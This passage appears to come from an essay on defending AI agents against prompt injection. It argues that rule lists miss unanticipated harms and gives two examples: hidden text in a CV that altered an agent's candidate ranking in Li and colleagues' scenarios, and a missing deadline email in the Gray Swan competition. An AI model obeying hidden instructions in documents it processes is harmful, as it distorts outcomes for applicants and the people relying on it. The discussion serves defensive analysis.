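But a rule covers only the harms someone thought to list. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, hidden text in a CV changed how an agent ranked job candidates. Ranking them was the agent's assigned task, and it didn't require sending data, running a file or entering a password. The missing deadline email in the Gray Swan competition is a similar case. A company could hold every ranking and summary for review, but someone would then have to read the CVs and the inbox to check them, which is the work the company gave the agent.
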